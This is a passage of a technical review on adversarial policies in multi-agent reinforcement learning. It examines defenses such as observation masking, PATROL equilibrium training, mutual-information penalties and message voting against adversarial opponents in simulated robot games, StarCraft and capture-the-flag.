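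Proofs that self-play reaches an equilibrium don't cover this case. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such a proof exists for zero-sum games with perfect information, where each player knows everything that has happened, as in chess. With imperfect information, self-play can oscillate and produce policies that are easy to exploit. The robots move simultaneously and don't observe each other's speed, so their games have imperfect information.

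Bansal and colleagues trained players against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. This makes it harder for a player to forget how to beat those versions, but it protects the player only against policies that arose during training. The older versions probably included some early blockers that couldn't stand up, but none that had practised for 20 million timesteps against one unchanging runner. Gleave made a related point to Filan about self-play, which descends from fictitious play, a method in which each side repeatedly computes its best response. If both players update after every 100,000 timesteps or so, neither gets close to a best response, and they can settle into a local equilibrium where small changes don't help but a very different policy would. He also expects that many updates in self-play just exploit some silly bug in the current opponent, though his experiments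 don't test this.

How non-transitive a game looks also depends on which policies are considered, as Gleave told Filan. His extreme example was an optimal policy with an added component that recognises one particular weak opponent and resigns. The altered policy still plays almost perfectly, but it loses to an opponent that any competent player would beat. This creates a cycle without changing the rules, and the same method could create one in practically any game of skill.

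Gleave and colleagues made the masked victim by hand rather than through self-play, so a sceptic could regard the cycle as partly their own construction. However, the masked victim is much less contrived than a policy that resigns. Ignoring the opponent is a natural response to an adversary that only harms those who watch it, and training against that adversary alone could plausibly produce a runner that does so. Even without the masked runner, the adversary's 86% win rate is enough evidence that self-play left the original runner exploitable.

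Gleave had no good measure of how non-transitive a set of policies is. He suggested training several players from different random starting points and looking for cycles among them, but warned that finding none doesn't guarantee that none exist. You Shall Not Pass had only one released runner and one released blocker, so nobody could have found a cycle there this way.

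## How far the mask protects against an attacker who responds to it

The adversary that won only 1% of its games against the masked runner had trained against a runner that could see it. An adaptive attacker would train a new adversary against the masked runner.

An attacker can adapt to the mask without special skill, and without knowing that it exists, because the attack needs only repeated games against the deployed victim, which already has the mask. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains an adversary against a masked victim, though it would take few resources. Gleave and colleagues reused adversaries trained against the unmasked victim, as did the replication in *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Bui and colleagues blinded the adversary rather than the victim.

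### Exploitability and its lower bounds

A victim's exploitability is how well the best possible opponent does against it. If $W(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)$ is the win rate of opponent $\pi_\alpha$ against victim $\pi_\nu$, then

$$E(\pi_\nu)=\max_{\pi_\alpha}W(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu).$$

Game theorists often subtract the opponent's win rate at equilibrium. This lowers every runner's figure by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons between runners.

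Nobody can test every opponent, but each one tested gives a lower bound on the best opponent's win rate. The adversary gives a bound of 86% against the normal runner, and the ordinary blocker gives a bound of 78% against the masked runner.

These bounds don't show that the masked runner is safer. Its true exploitability could be anywhere from 78% up, and the normal runner's anywhere from 86% up. The 86% also took much more effort to find, since it comes from the best of five trained adversaries, whereas the 78% required no attack. In the replication, the order is reversed, with bounds of 70% for the normal runner and 75% for the masked one.

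The replication's masked kickers were easier still to exploit, since an attacker could beat them with a limp goalie, without training anything.

An attacker probably could push the masked runner's 78% loss rate higher, for two reasons. First, self-play had apparently stopped improving the ordinary blocker against a runner that could see it, but the blocker never trained against a masked runner, so small changes may well help there. Second, the masked runner is predictable, because nothing the blocker does can change how it runs until they first make contact. An attacker can therefore learn where the runner's feet will land and put an obstacle there.

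### Using the mask in only some games

A defender doesn't have to use the mask in every game. Suppose that the attacker has only the two known opponents, and that the defender decides at random before each game whether to apply the mask and keeps the decision secret. The four measured win rates then define a small zero-sum game:

| Share of games won by the blocker | Unmasked runner | Masked runner |
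|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

If the runner never has the mask, the attacker sends the adversary and wins 86% of games. If the runner always has it, the attacker sends the ordinary blocker and wins 78%. If the runner plays unmasked in a share $p$ of games, the ordinary blocker and the adversary win, in percent,

$$47p+78(1-p)=78-31p\qquad\text{and}\qquad 86p+1(1-p)=1+85p.$$

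The two win rates are equal at $p=77/116$, or about 0.66, which leaves the mask on in about 34% of games. Each opponent then wins about 57% of the time, and any other share lets one of them win more.

The attacker can guarantee the same 57% by sending the ordinary blocker in 73% of games and the adversary in 27%, because the defender then gains nothing by changing how often it uses the mask. The result is similar with the replication's win rates, where the defender should use the mask in about 20% of games to hold both opponents to about 56%.

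If a defender could recognise its opponent and apply the mask only against the adversary, the ordinary blocker would win 47% of games and the adversary 1%. Even if the defender misjudged one opponent in ten, they would win only about 50% and 10%. Gleave and colleagues list detection as future work in their slides and suggest modelling the victim's activations, which look unusual when it faces an adversary.

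The 57% from random masking and the recognition figures apply only if the attacker does not adapt. An attacker could adapt, for instance, by training an adversary that starts out like an ordinary blocker and drops to the floor later.

### A game in which the attacker chooses again

The closest published case of an attacker responding to a mask comes from a different kind of game, capture the flag. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) simulates teams that move between points on a map. Attackers try to reach flags, and defenders try to catch them first. The defenders all follow the same fixed rule, but a central program can hide part of the map from each defender before the game starts. A defender can't enter the hidden part, so the mask restricts its movements as well as its information.

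Frost and colleagues look for good masks with a method called Double Oracle. It starts with a small table of strategies like the one above and works out how often each side should use each strategy. It then searches all available strategies for the best reply to each side's mixture, adds those replies to the table and solves it again. It stops when new replies no longer improve the result.

In the smallest test, one defender guards one flag on a map of 12 points and always walks towards the nearest attacker. The attacker can take the shortest route, take an evasive route, or plan a few steps ahead. When the defender can see the whole map, both the shortest and the evasive route succeed.

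The first mask stopped the attacker's evasive route, but the attacker could still capture the flag by switching to the shortest route. Another mask stopped the shortest route but not the evasive one. By choosing between these two masks at random, the defender limited the attacker to an average of half a flag per game. Further rounds produced two masks that each stopped both routes. The defender's rule makes it stand still when it sees no attacker, so some of the masks kept it in a better position by hiding the attacker at the right moment.

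On larger maps based on real streets, with two attackers, the method reduced the average number of captures but didn't eliminate them:

| Average captures per game | Full view | Random masks | Masks found by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points, defenders chase | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 100 points, defenders patrol | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| 200 points, defenders patrol | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

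A well-chosen mask can therefore still work after an attacker switches strategy, though the first mask found may not. But these attackers only choose among three fixed rules and never learn a new one. A mask that stops all three could still fail against a fourth, just as a runner that is safe from two known blockers could lose to a newly trained one.

### What happened when the attacker retrained

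Gleave and colleagues did repeat their attack against their other defense, a runner they had fine-tuned (trained further) against a mix of the adversary and the ordinary blocker. The fine-tuning lasted 20 million timesteps, as long as the adversary's training. Without the ordinary blocker in the mix, the runner forgot how to play against ordinary opponents.

They then trained a new adversary against the fine-tuned runner:

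| Share of games won by the blocker | Ordinary opponent | Original adversary | Adversary trained against this runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal runner | 47% | 86% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned runner | 57% | about 10% | 88% |
| Masked runner | 78% | 1% | none trained |

Before the second attack, the fine-tuned runner looked much safer than the normal one, because neither of the opponents it had trained against won more than 57% of games. The second attack raised that maximum to 88%. The 78% figure for the masked runner is no more reliable than the 57% was, because it also comes from opponents that never trained against the defended runner.

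The new adversary lies prone and trips the runner, whereas the original made it fall without contact. Gleave interprets this change as a sign that fine-tuning made the runner meaningfully more robust. It does suggest that the runner became harder to confuse. But the fine-tuned runner was no better off against an attacker who retrained. It won 12% of games against the new adversary, while the normal runner won 14% against the original.

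An adversary trained against a masked runner would also have to rely on physical contact, because its pose can no longer influence the runner. The fine-tuning results suggest that contact could be enough to win. The fine-tuned runner lost most games even though it could see the body on the ground, and a masked runner can't see where to step. However, the adversary that beat the fine-tuned runner may also depend on being seen, if its pose draws the runner towards its legs. The mask would prevent that, so the adversary would have to find another way to trip the runner.

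Playing the new adversary against the masked runner would be a quick first test because it needs no further training. The result would also matter for a defender that uses the mask at random. According to the slides, the new adversary won 76% of games against the original, unmasked runner. If it wins $x$ percent against the masked one, then against a runner that has the mask on in 34% of games it wins

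$$0.66\times76+0.34x.$$

This is more than 57% if $x$ is above about 21. If the new adversary did as well against the masked runner as the ordinary blocker does, it would win at least 76% of games however often the defender used the mask. Random masking helps only because each of the two known opponents is weak against one version of the runner, so it would lose that advantage against an opponent that beats both versions.

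Attackers have also switched methods in the board game Go. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, the first adversary exploited a Go program's habit of passing (giving up a turn) at the wrong time. The researchers then forbade the program to pass while it still had legal moves outside its own territory. This made the first attack impossible, but a newly trained adversary learned a different one. Like the mask, the rule completely blocks one method of attack without changing the network.

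Repeating the defense doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gleave and colleagues suggest that repeated fine-tuning might protect against a range of adversaries. *Iterated adversarial training* reports a test of this idea in Go, with nine rounds of alternately training the victim and an adversary. A new adversary still beat the final victim in 81% of games when the victim searched 512 positions for each move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. The runner has no comparable search to extend, because its network computes each action directly from the current input.

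### Training towards an equilibrium

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that retraining against known adversaries is the wrong approach because an attacker can always train another one. They also found that training the two sides in turn often fails to converge, even in simple games. Their method, PATROL, instead tries to find a Nash equilibrium directly.

Let $V(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be player 1's expected reward in a zero-sum game. At an equilibrium $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$,

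$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)\le V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\le V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)$$

for all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The right-hand inequality means that no opponent can push player 1 below its equilibrium reward. Player 1's exploitability is then exactly the win rate of its equilibrium opponent, so a defender who had found the equilibrium would know the figure instead of just a lower bound.

PATROL trains several policies for each side, two in the main experiments. In each round, it trains each policy against the opponent in this population that does best against it. At the end, it keeps the strongest policy for each side. In ordinary self-play, by contrast, a player may rarely meet the opponent currently most dangerous to it.

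Guo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method approaches an equilibrium as training continues, but the proof doesn't establish how close a particular robot is when its training stops. They also point out that the guaranteed level of performance depends on the game and may be low. If the rules favour the other side, a robot with good worst-case play can still lose most games. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, the side they call player 1 won only 24% of games against its own training partner.

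The PATROL paper first tested its defense in seven simple games with known equilibria, and the defense found all of them. In the robot games, the paper trained new adversaries against the defended players, which nobody has done for the mask. It used both the original attack and the attack by Wu and colleagues that tries to disturb the victim's actions. In every game, the adversaries won less often on average than the victim's own training partner. They also generally did worse than adversaries trained against self-play victims, although the difference was small in Sumo Ants.

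This is much better evidence than any available for the mask, but it doesn't prove that the players are at an equilibrium. The training partner was a stronger opponent than the adversaries, so the adversaries weren't best responses. A more effective search might find an opponent stronger than both.

PATROL also avoids the mask's main drawback. In You Shall Not Pass, the players released by OpenAI won 13% and 32% of games against the two PATROL players, compared with 28% and 38% against players that Guo and colleagues trained through self-play. In Guo and colleagues' videos, PATROL players ignore the odd movements of adversaries trained against self-play victims. They therefore seem to get the mask's benefit while still being able to respond to an opponent that really blocks. However, PATROL takes more computation because it has to train new players, while the mask requires no training.

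### Attackers outside the contest

The mask and PATROL both assume that the defender knows who the opponent is. Peng, Zheng and colleagues trained attackers that take no direct part in the victim's task (*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The attackers are neutral units in StarCraft II, where the victim fights someone else, and other cars on the road in a driving simulator.

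The StarCraft victims had trained with neutral units that moved at random. Peng and colleagues then held the victims' policies fixed and trained the neutral units to make the victims fail. These attackers earn rewards for damage to the victims and delays to their task, so they don't need to know how the victims' reward works. Each attacker sees only part of the game, so a network with memory estimates these rewards from what the attackers have observed so far.

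| Share of games the victims won | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one marine on each side | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight marines on each side | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, mixed armies | 96% | 0% |
| Highway | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% |

Like the mask, retraining the victims made them play worse when there was no attack. In one StarCraft scenario, it raised their win rate under attack from 0 to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL worked better at first. In the game with one marine on each side, the victim won 82% of games under attack and 98% without one. After Peng and colleagues retrained the attackers and changed how many there were, the victim's win rate under attack dropped to 38%. PATROL's guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games,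 so this result doesn't contradict it, but it does show how narrow the guarantee is.

Peng and colleagues don't test which of the victims' inputs the attack depends on. The victims may have learned to respond badly to bystanders that behave in unfamiliar ways, as Lim and Soh's robot did with the human across the road. But physical interference could also explain much of the result. A neutral unit can get in the way without attacking anyone, and a car can block a lane or cause a collision. The driving attackers try to cause collisions and late arrivals, among other failures, and both can happen without the victim misreading anything.

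Masking one opponent wouldn't stop these attacks. In StarCraft, it would hide the enemy that the victim has to fight and leave the neutral units visible. If the neutral units stay out of the fight, hiding them instead might barely affect the victim's performance, but it would block only attacks that work through the victim's observations. In the driving simulator, any nearby car could be an attacker, and the victim has to observe nearby cars to avoid a crash.

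## Limiting what a policy takes from its opponent

The mask hides the opponent's pose completely, so a masked runner cannot see an ordinary blocker coming. A milder limit might leave a player the information it needs in ordinary games while giving an adversary less to exploit. Researchers have built such limits for simulated defenders, boxing robots and cooperating teams, but nobody seems to have tried them on the players that Gleave and colleagues attacked.

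### Hiding parts of a map

In the capture-the-flag game of Frost and colleagues, the mask hides the same points of the map throughout, so a defender loses sight of an attacker only while the attacker stands on one of them. The mask removes the attacker from the defender's input instead of replacing it with something false. The masked runner, by contrast, has to act on input that always shows the blocker in its starting pose.

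Frost and colleagues call the full set of masks, one for each defender, a visibility profile. Each mask must leave visible a connected piece of the map that contains the defender's starting point, at least one flag and at least one attacker's starting point. The masks hide teammates as well as attackers, which can disrupt the defenders' coordination.

Let $J(a,p)$ be the expected number of captures when the attackers follow rule $a$ and the defenders use profile $p$. The central program that chooses the masks looks for the random mixture of profiles, $y$, that solves

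$$\min_{y}\max_{z}\sum_{p}\sum_{a}y(p)\,J(a,p)\,z(a),$$

where $z$ is the attackers' mixture of rules. Neither side knows the other's choice in advance. The calculation is the same as for a runner that wears its mask in only some games, but the table is far larger. With $n$ defenders and $|V|$ points, there can be almost $2^{n|V|}$ profiles. For two defenders on a map of 100 points, that limit is about $10^{60}$.

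The Double Oracle method adds only each side's best replies to the other's current mixture, so it need not fill in the whole table. It starts with a full view for every defender and one randomly chosen attacking rule, and estimates each new entry from 20 simulated games.

The attackers' search is exact because they have only three rules to compare. For the defenders' search, Frost and colleagues train a neural network that deletes points from the defenders' maps one at a time and then finalizes them. Its reward is minus the number of captures in a simulated game. Early in training, the reward is also higher if the defenders finish close to the attackers, because captures alone give the network too little to learn from.

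On the 12-point map, the method ended with masks that allowed no captures, so no other mask could do better against these attackers. The attacking rule that plans a few steps ahead never did well enough to enter the table.

Two of the masks found there work by making the defender stand still at the right moment. With full view, it steps towards the attacker even when waiting would be better, so the masks correct a crude rule rather than protect the defender from a misleading pose. A runner that stopped whenever its opponent disappeared from view would lose.

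On the larger maps, only carefully chosen masks helped. Masks picked at random made almost no difference or did harm.

Each average number of captures there covers ten random starting arrangements. For the chasing defenders, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.50, and the spread of the results is consistent with the masks preventing the only capture in three arrangements and changing nothing in the other seven. In some arrangements, one side's starting advantage was so large that no mask could have changed the result.

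One arrangement on the 200-point map shows how closely the masks depend on the attackers they were chosen for. With full view, the patrolling defenders conceded the maximum of two captures. The method then found masks that stopped the attackers completely, but captures rose again when a new attacking rule entered the table. This happened twice before the method found masks that held all three rules to zero captures in the seventh round. Each new rule immediately became the one the attackers used most. Frost and colleagues regard this overfitting as a critical limitation.

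The same procedure could choose which of the 24 entries to hide from the runner in You Shall Not Pass. There are about 17 million combinations, so a search would again have to replace a full table. The attacker would train a new adversary in each round, so partial masks would be tested against an attacker who adapts to them. Training one adversary took Gleave and colleagues around eight hours.

### Boxing robots with separate balance and tactics

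Another approach is to withhold the opponent's state from the part of a controller that moves the joints. If a victim falls because its network confuses the two bodies, as Volodin suggests, a balance controller that never receives the opponent's pose can't confuse them. Two controllers for humanoid boxing have this structure, although neither team designed it as a defense.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, first trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to copy the recorded movements of professional boxers. They then compressed this skill into a motion decoder $D$. The decoder is a network that takes the state of the robot's own body, $s$, and a code of 32 numbers, $z$, and sets target positions for the robot's 29 joints. A separate tactical policy $g$ chooses the code:

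$$a=D(s,z),\qquad z=g(s,o).$$

Only $o$ describes the opponent, so the opponent's pose can affect the joints only through the code. Yin and colleagues also restrict the codes to the surface of a sphere, which keeps them within a fixed range.

In an earlier version of the paper by Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026), $o$ consists of 12 numbers, which give the positions of the robot's fists relative to the opponent's torso and of the opponent's fists relative to the robot's torso. The opponent can change these numbers only by moving its torso or fists, so twisting a leg has no effect on this input unless the torso or a fist moves too.

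*X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the opponent even less influence. Its tactical policy receives 15 numbers about the opponent and chooses one of 17 commands: six punches, four steps, four dodges, two turns and standing idle. A second network, the tracker, then carries out a recorded movement for that command. The tracker receives the robot's own body state, its recent actions, the layout of its skeleton and the recorded movement, but nothing about the opponent. The tactical policy can't interrupt a movement, so the opponent's pose can affect only which of the 17 movements comes next.

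An opponent could still attack by provoking a dodge or a punch at a bad moment, or by knocking the robot over. A short input does not protect a policy by itself, as the failures of Lim and Soh's robot show.

Bouts between the two systems also show that a boxer can fall very often even when its balance controller receives nothing about the opponent. Liu and colleagues played X-Box against RoboStriker in 16,384 bouts, using four robot models. X-Box won 97.6%, and about 91% of all bouts ended in its favour because RoboStriker fell. When both sides used the G1, the robot for which Yin and colleagues had built their system, RoboStriker fell in 96% of bouts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to RoboStriker's codes having to handle balance and tactics at once. Punches must also have caused some falls, and the results don't separate these from falls caused by RoboStriker's reactions to what it observed.

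Falls were much rarer when Liu and colleagues gave both sides the X-Box tracker and changed only how the tactical policies learned. About 7% of those bouts ended in a fall, and 69% went to the time limit. The low-level controllers did not use the opponent's state in any of these bouts, so the difference in falls must have other causes, such as how well each controller keeps its balance.

Neither team reports training an adversary against a fully trained boxer. X-Box's training comes closest. In each of ten rounds, it trained a new policy for each player against frozen opponents, but those opponents were mixtures of earlier policies, and the new policies joined the population that the next round trained against. Yin and colleagues also trained one boxer against a single fixed opponent, and it lost 84% of its bouts to RoboStriker. They don't specify which opponent it trained against, so this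 result can't count as a failed attempt to exploit RoboStriker.

Yin and colleagues argue theoretically that their training approaches a Nash equilibrium, provided that each update comes close to a best response. But the equilibrium is for a game in which both boxers move through the decoder. The argument wouldn't cover an attacker who sets the joints directly, because that attacker could take up poses the decoder never produces. A boxer loses as soon as any part of it except a foot touches the ground, so the attacker would have to confuse its opponent while standing rather than by lying down.

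Separating balance from tactics might therefore limit adversarial policies, but it has not been tested as a defense. Yin and colleagues already have a suitable comparison, a boxer that sets all 29 joints directly without a decoder. Training new adversaries against both boxers and counting falls without contact would show whether the separation helps.

### A penalty on using information

A designer can also leave the whole input in place and penalize the policy for depending on it. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) does this with a method called MIR3, for teams that share a reward and in which a fault or an attacker may take over one member. The method is meant to let the other members keep working without being misled.

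Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. MIR3 trains each team to maximise

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t \big(r_t-\lambda I(h_t;a_t)\big)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $a_t$ the agents' actions and $h_t$ the history of what they have observed and done. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The mutual information is

$$I(h;a)=\mathbb E_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a\mid h)\,\|\,p(a)\big)\big].$$

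Here $p(a)$ is how often the policy takes each action overall, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much its action probabilities in a particular situation differ from those overall frequencies. The penalty is zero for a policy that acts the same way whatever it observes.

An invented example shows how this differs from a mask. A blocker reaches left or right equally often, and a runner gets through, earning one point, if it dodges to the other side. If the runner dodges away from the reach with probability $q$, the mutual information in bits is

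$$I=1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

Maximising $q-\lambda I$ gives $q=1/(1+2^{-1/\lambda})$. If an adversary always feints, reaching to one side and then blocking the other, the same runner gets past it with probability $1-q$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Gets past the honest blocker | Gets past the feinting blocker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| Very large | 50% | 50% |

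The runner relies on the reach completely when there is no penalty and ignores it, as a masked runner would, when the penalty is very large. Penalties in between make it rely on the reach partially, but any gain against the feinting blocker brings an equal loss against the honest one. A real policy can do better if some of its observations are useless in ordinary play, because it can ignore those without playing worse against ordinary opponents.

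The penalty in MIR3 covers the whole history, not only the part about other agents. This could be a serious problem for a humanoid, whose motor commands must depend closely on its own joints to keep it upright. For the runner, a more suitable penalty would be $I(a;p\mid s)$, the information its action carries about the opponent's pose $p$ once the rest of its input, $s$, is known. The full mask makes this zero. Nobody seems to have trained a player in the robot games with a narrower penalty of this kind.

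The paper proves that the MIR3 objective is a lower bound on a measure of robustness. That measure adds the team's performance without an attack to its average worst-case performance over every possible choice of hostile members. Because the measure averages over these choices, the proof doesn't guarantee a minimum performance against any particular attack. The mutual information is too hard to calculate exactly, so the training uses an estimate of an upper bound on it.

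The experiments did let the attacker adapt. They covered six StarCraft II battles and a task in which ten small robots must gather in one place. After training each team, the experimenters fixed its policies and trained a worst-case adversary to control one member, much as Gleave and colleagues had trained an adversarial opponent against a fixed policy. MIR3 held up better than four earlier methods that prepare for adversaries during training. In one battle, members of an unprotected team followed the adversary-controlled unit forward without attacking until the enemy killed them, while the MIR3 team kept concentrating its fire. With real robots in a two-metre arena, MIR3 earned 14% more reward than the best alternative.

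These results don't isolate the harm a hostile teammate does through what the rest of the team observes. A hostile teammate can also do damage just by refusing to fight, and a more independent team would cope better with that too.

The method adds only 3% to 17% to training time, but the penalty needs careful tuning. In the one battle used to test this, performance collapsed both with and without an attack once the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, went above 0.0005.

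MIR3 is also designed for situations with many possible threats. According to its paper, training directly against worst-case adversaries may work better when there are only one or a few. You Shall Not Pass has a single opponent, which favours methods such as PATROL.

In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) attack one member of a team and then the members whose behaviour changes most in response. They found existing robust training methods highly susceptible to this attack. MIR3 teams may resist it better because their members react less to each other, but they may also be worse at helping a member in trouble. The tests with a single hostile member don't show which effect is larger.

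### Voting over messages

Each physical X-Box robot calculates the positions of its own fists and sends them to its opponent, which doesn't measure them directly. A robot could therefore send false positions without making any unusual movement.

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a defense against false messages within a team. Each of $N$ agents receives $N-1$ messages, and an attacker can change up to $C$ of them, fewer than half, in any way at every step. The receiver doesn't know which messages are false.

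Their method, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), trains a policy $\hat\pi$ that acts on its own history $\tau$ and only $k$ messages, drawn at random. In use, the agent runs this policy once on every possible subset of $k$ messages. If it has a fixed list of actions, it takes the one that the most subsets lead to:

$$\tilde\pi(\tau,m)=\arg\max_a\sum_{[m]_k}\mathbf 1\big[\hat\pi(\tau,[m]_k)=a\big].$$

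If the agent's actions are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each component. Every message is used, but each affects only a limited share of the votes.

For a vote to be safe, the winning action needs more votes than there are subsets containing a false message:

$$u_{\max}>\binom{N-1}{k}-\binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

At least one of its votes then came from a subset of honest messages. The median requires more than half of all subsets to be honest, which ensures that it lies between values that honest subsets produced. With ten agents, each receives nine messages:

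| False messages | Honest subsets, $k=1$ | Honest subsets, $k=2$ | Honest subsets, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 9 | 28 of 36 | 56 of 84 |
| 2 | 7 of 9 | 21 of 36 | 35 of 84 |
| 3 | 6 of 9 | 15 of 36 | 20 of 84 |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 10 of 36 | 10 of 84 |

Smaller subsets tolerate more false messages but give the policy less information. Sun and colleagues used pairs, the largest size at which most subsets contain only honest messages when two messages are false.

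When the voting condition holds at every step, false messages can't push the agent's reward below the worst it could get from honest subsets. This guarantee applies to any method of writing false messages, including new ones. It doesn't cover attacks on the agents' actions, such as the one by Lee and colleagues.

Sun and colleagues tested AME in a food-collecting game, an inventory management simulation and an image recognition task. Some of their attackers used reinforcement learning to find the messages that lowered the victim's reward most. With one or two false messages, agents using AME earned about as much in the food and inventory tasks as they did without an attack, and with three they still did better than the alternatives. Agents without a defense, and agents trained against such attackers, sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. Similarly, the masked runner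 did better against the adversary than the unmasked runner did.

The guarantee for continuous actions is weaker than it sounds for a humanoid. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving speed, where if uncorrupted messages lead to speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is also safe. But if half the uncorrupted subsets lead a runner to dodge left and half to dodge right, the median may send it straight into the blocker. AME also takes the median for each joint separately, so it could combine joint positions into a pose that no single subset produced and that the robot can't hold.

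A larger obstacle is that the method needs several sources with an honest majority. In a two-player game, everything the victim observes about its opponent depends on one body. With $N=2$, the requirement that $C<(N-1)/2$ allows no false messages. Splitting the pose into joint angles wouldn't help, because the adversary controls every one of them. Several cameras could outvote one that an attacker had tampered with, but they would all correctly show the adversary lying on the floor, and the runner would still fall.
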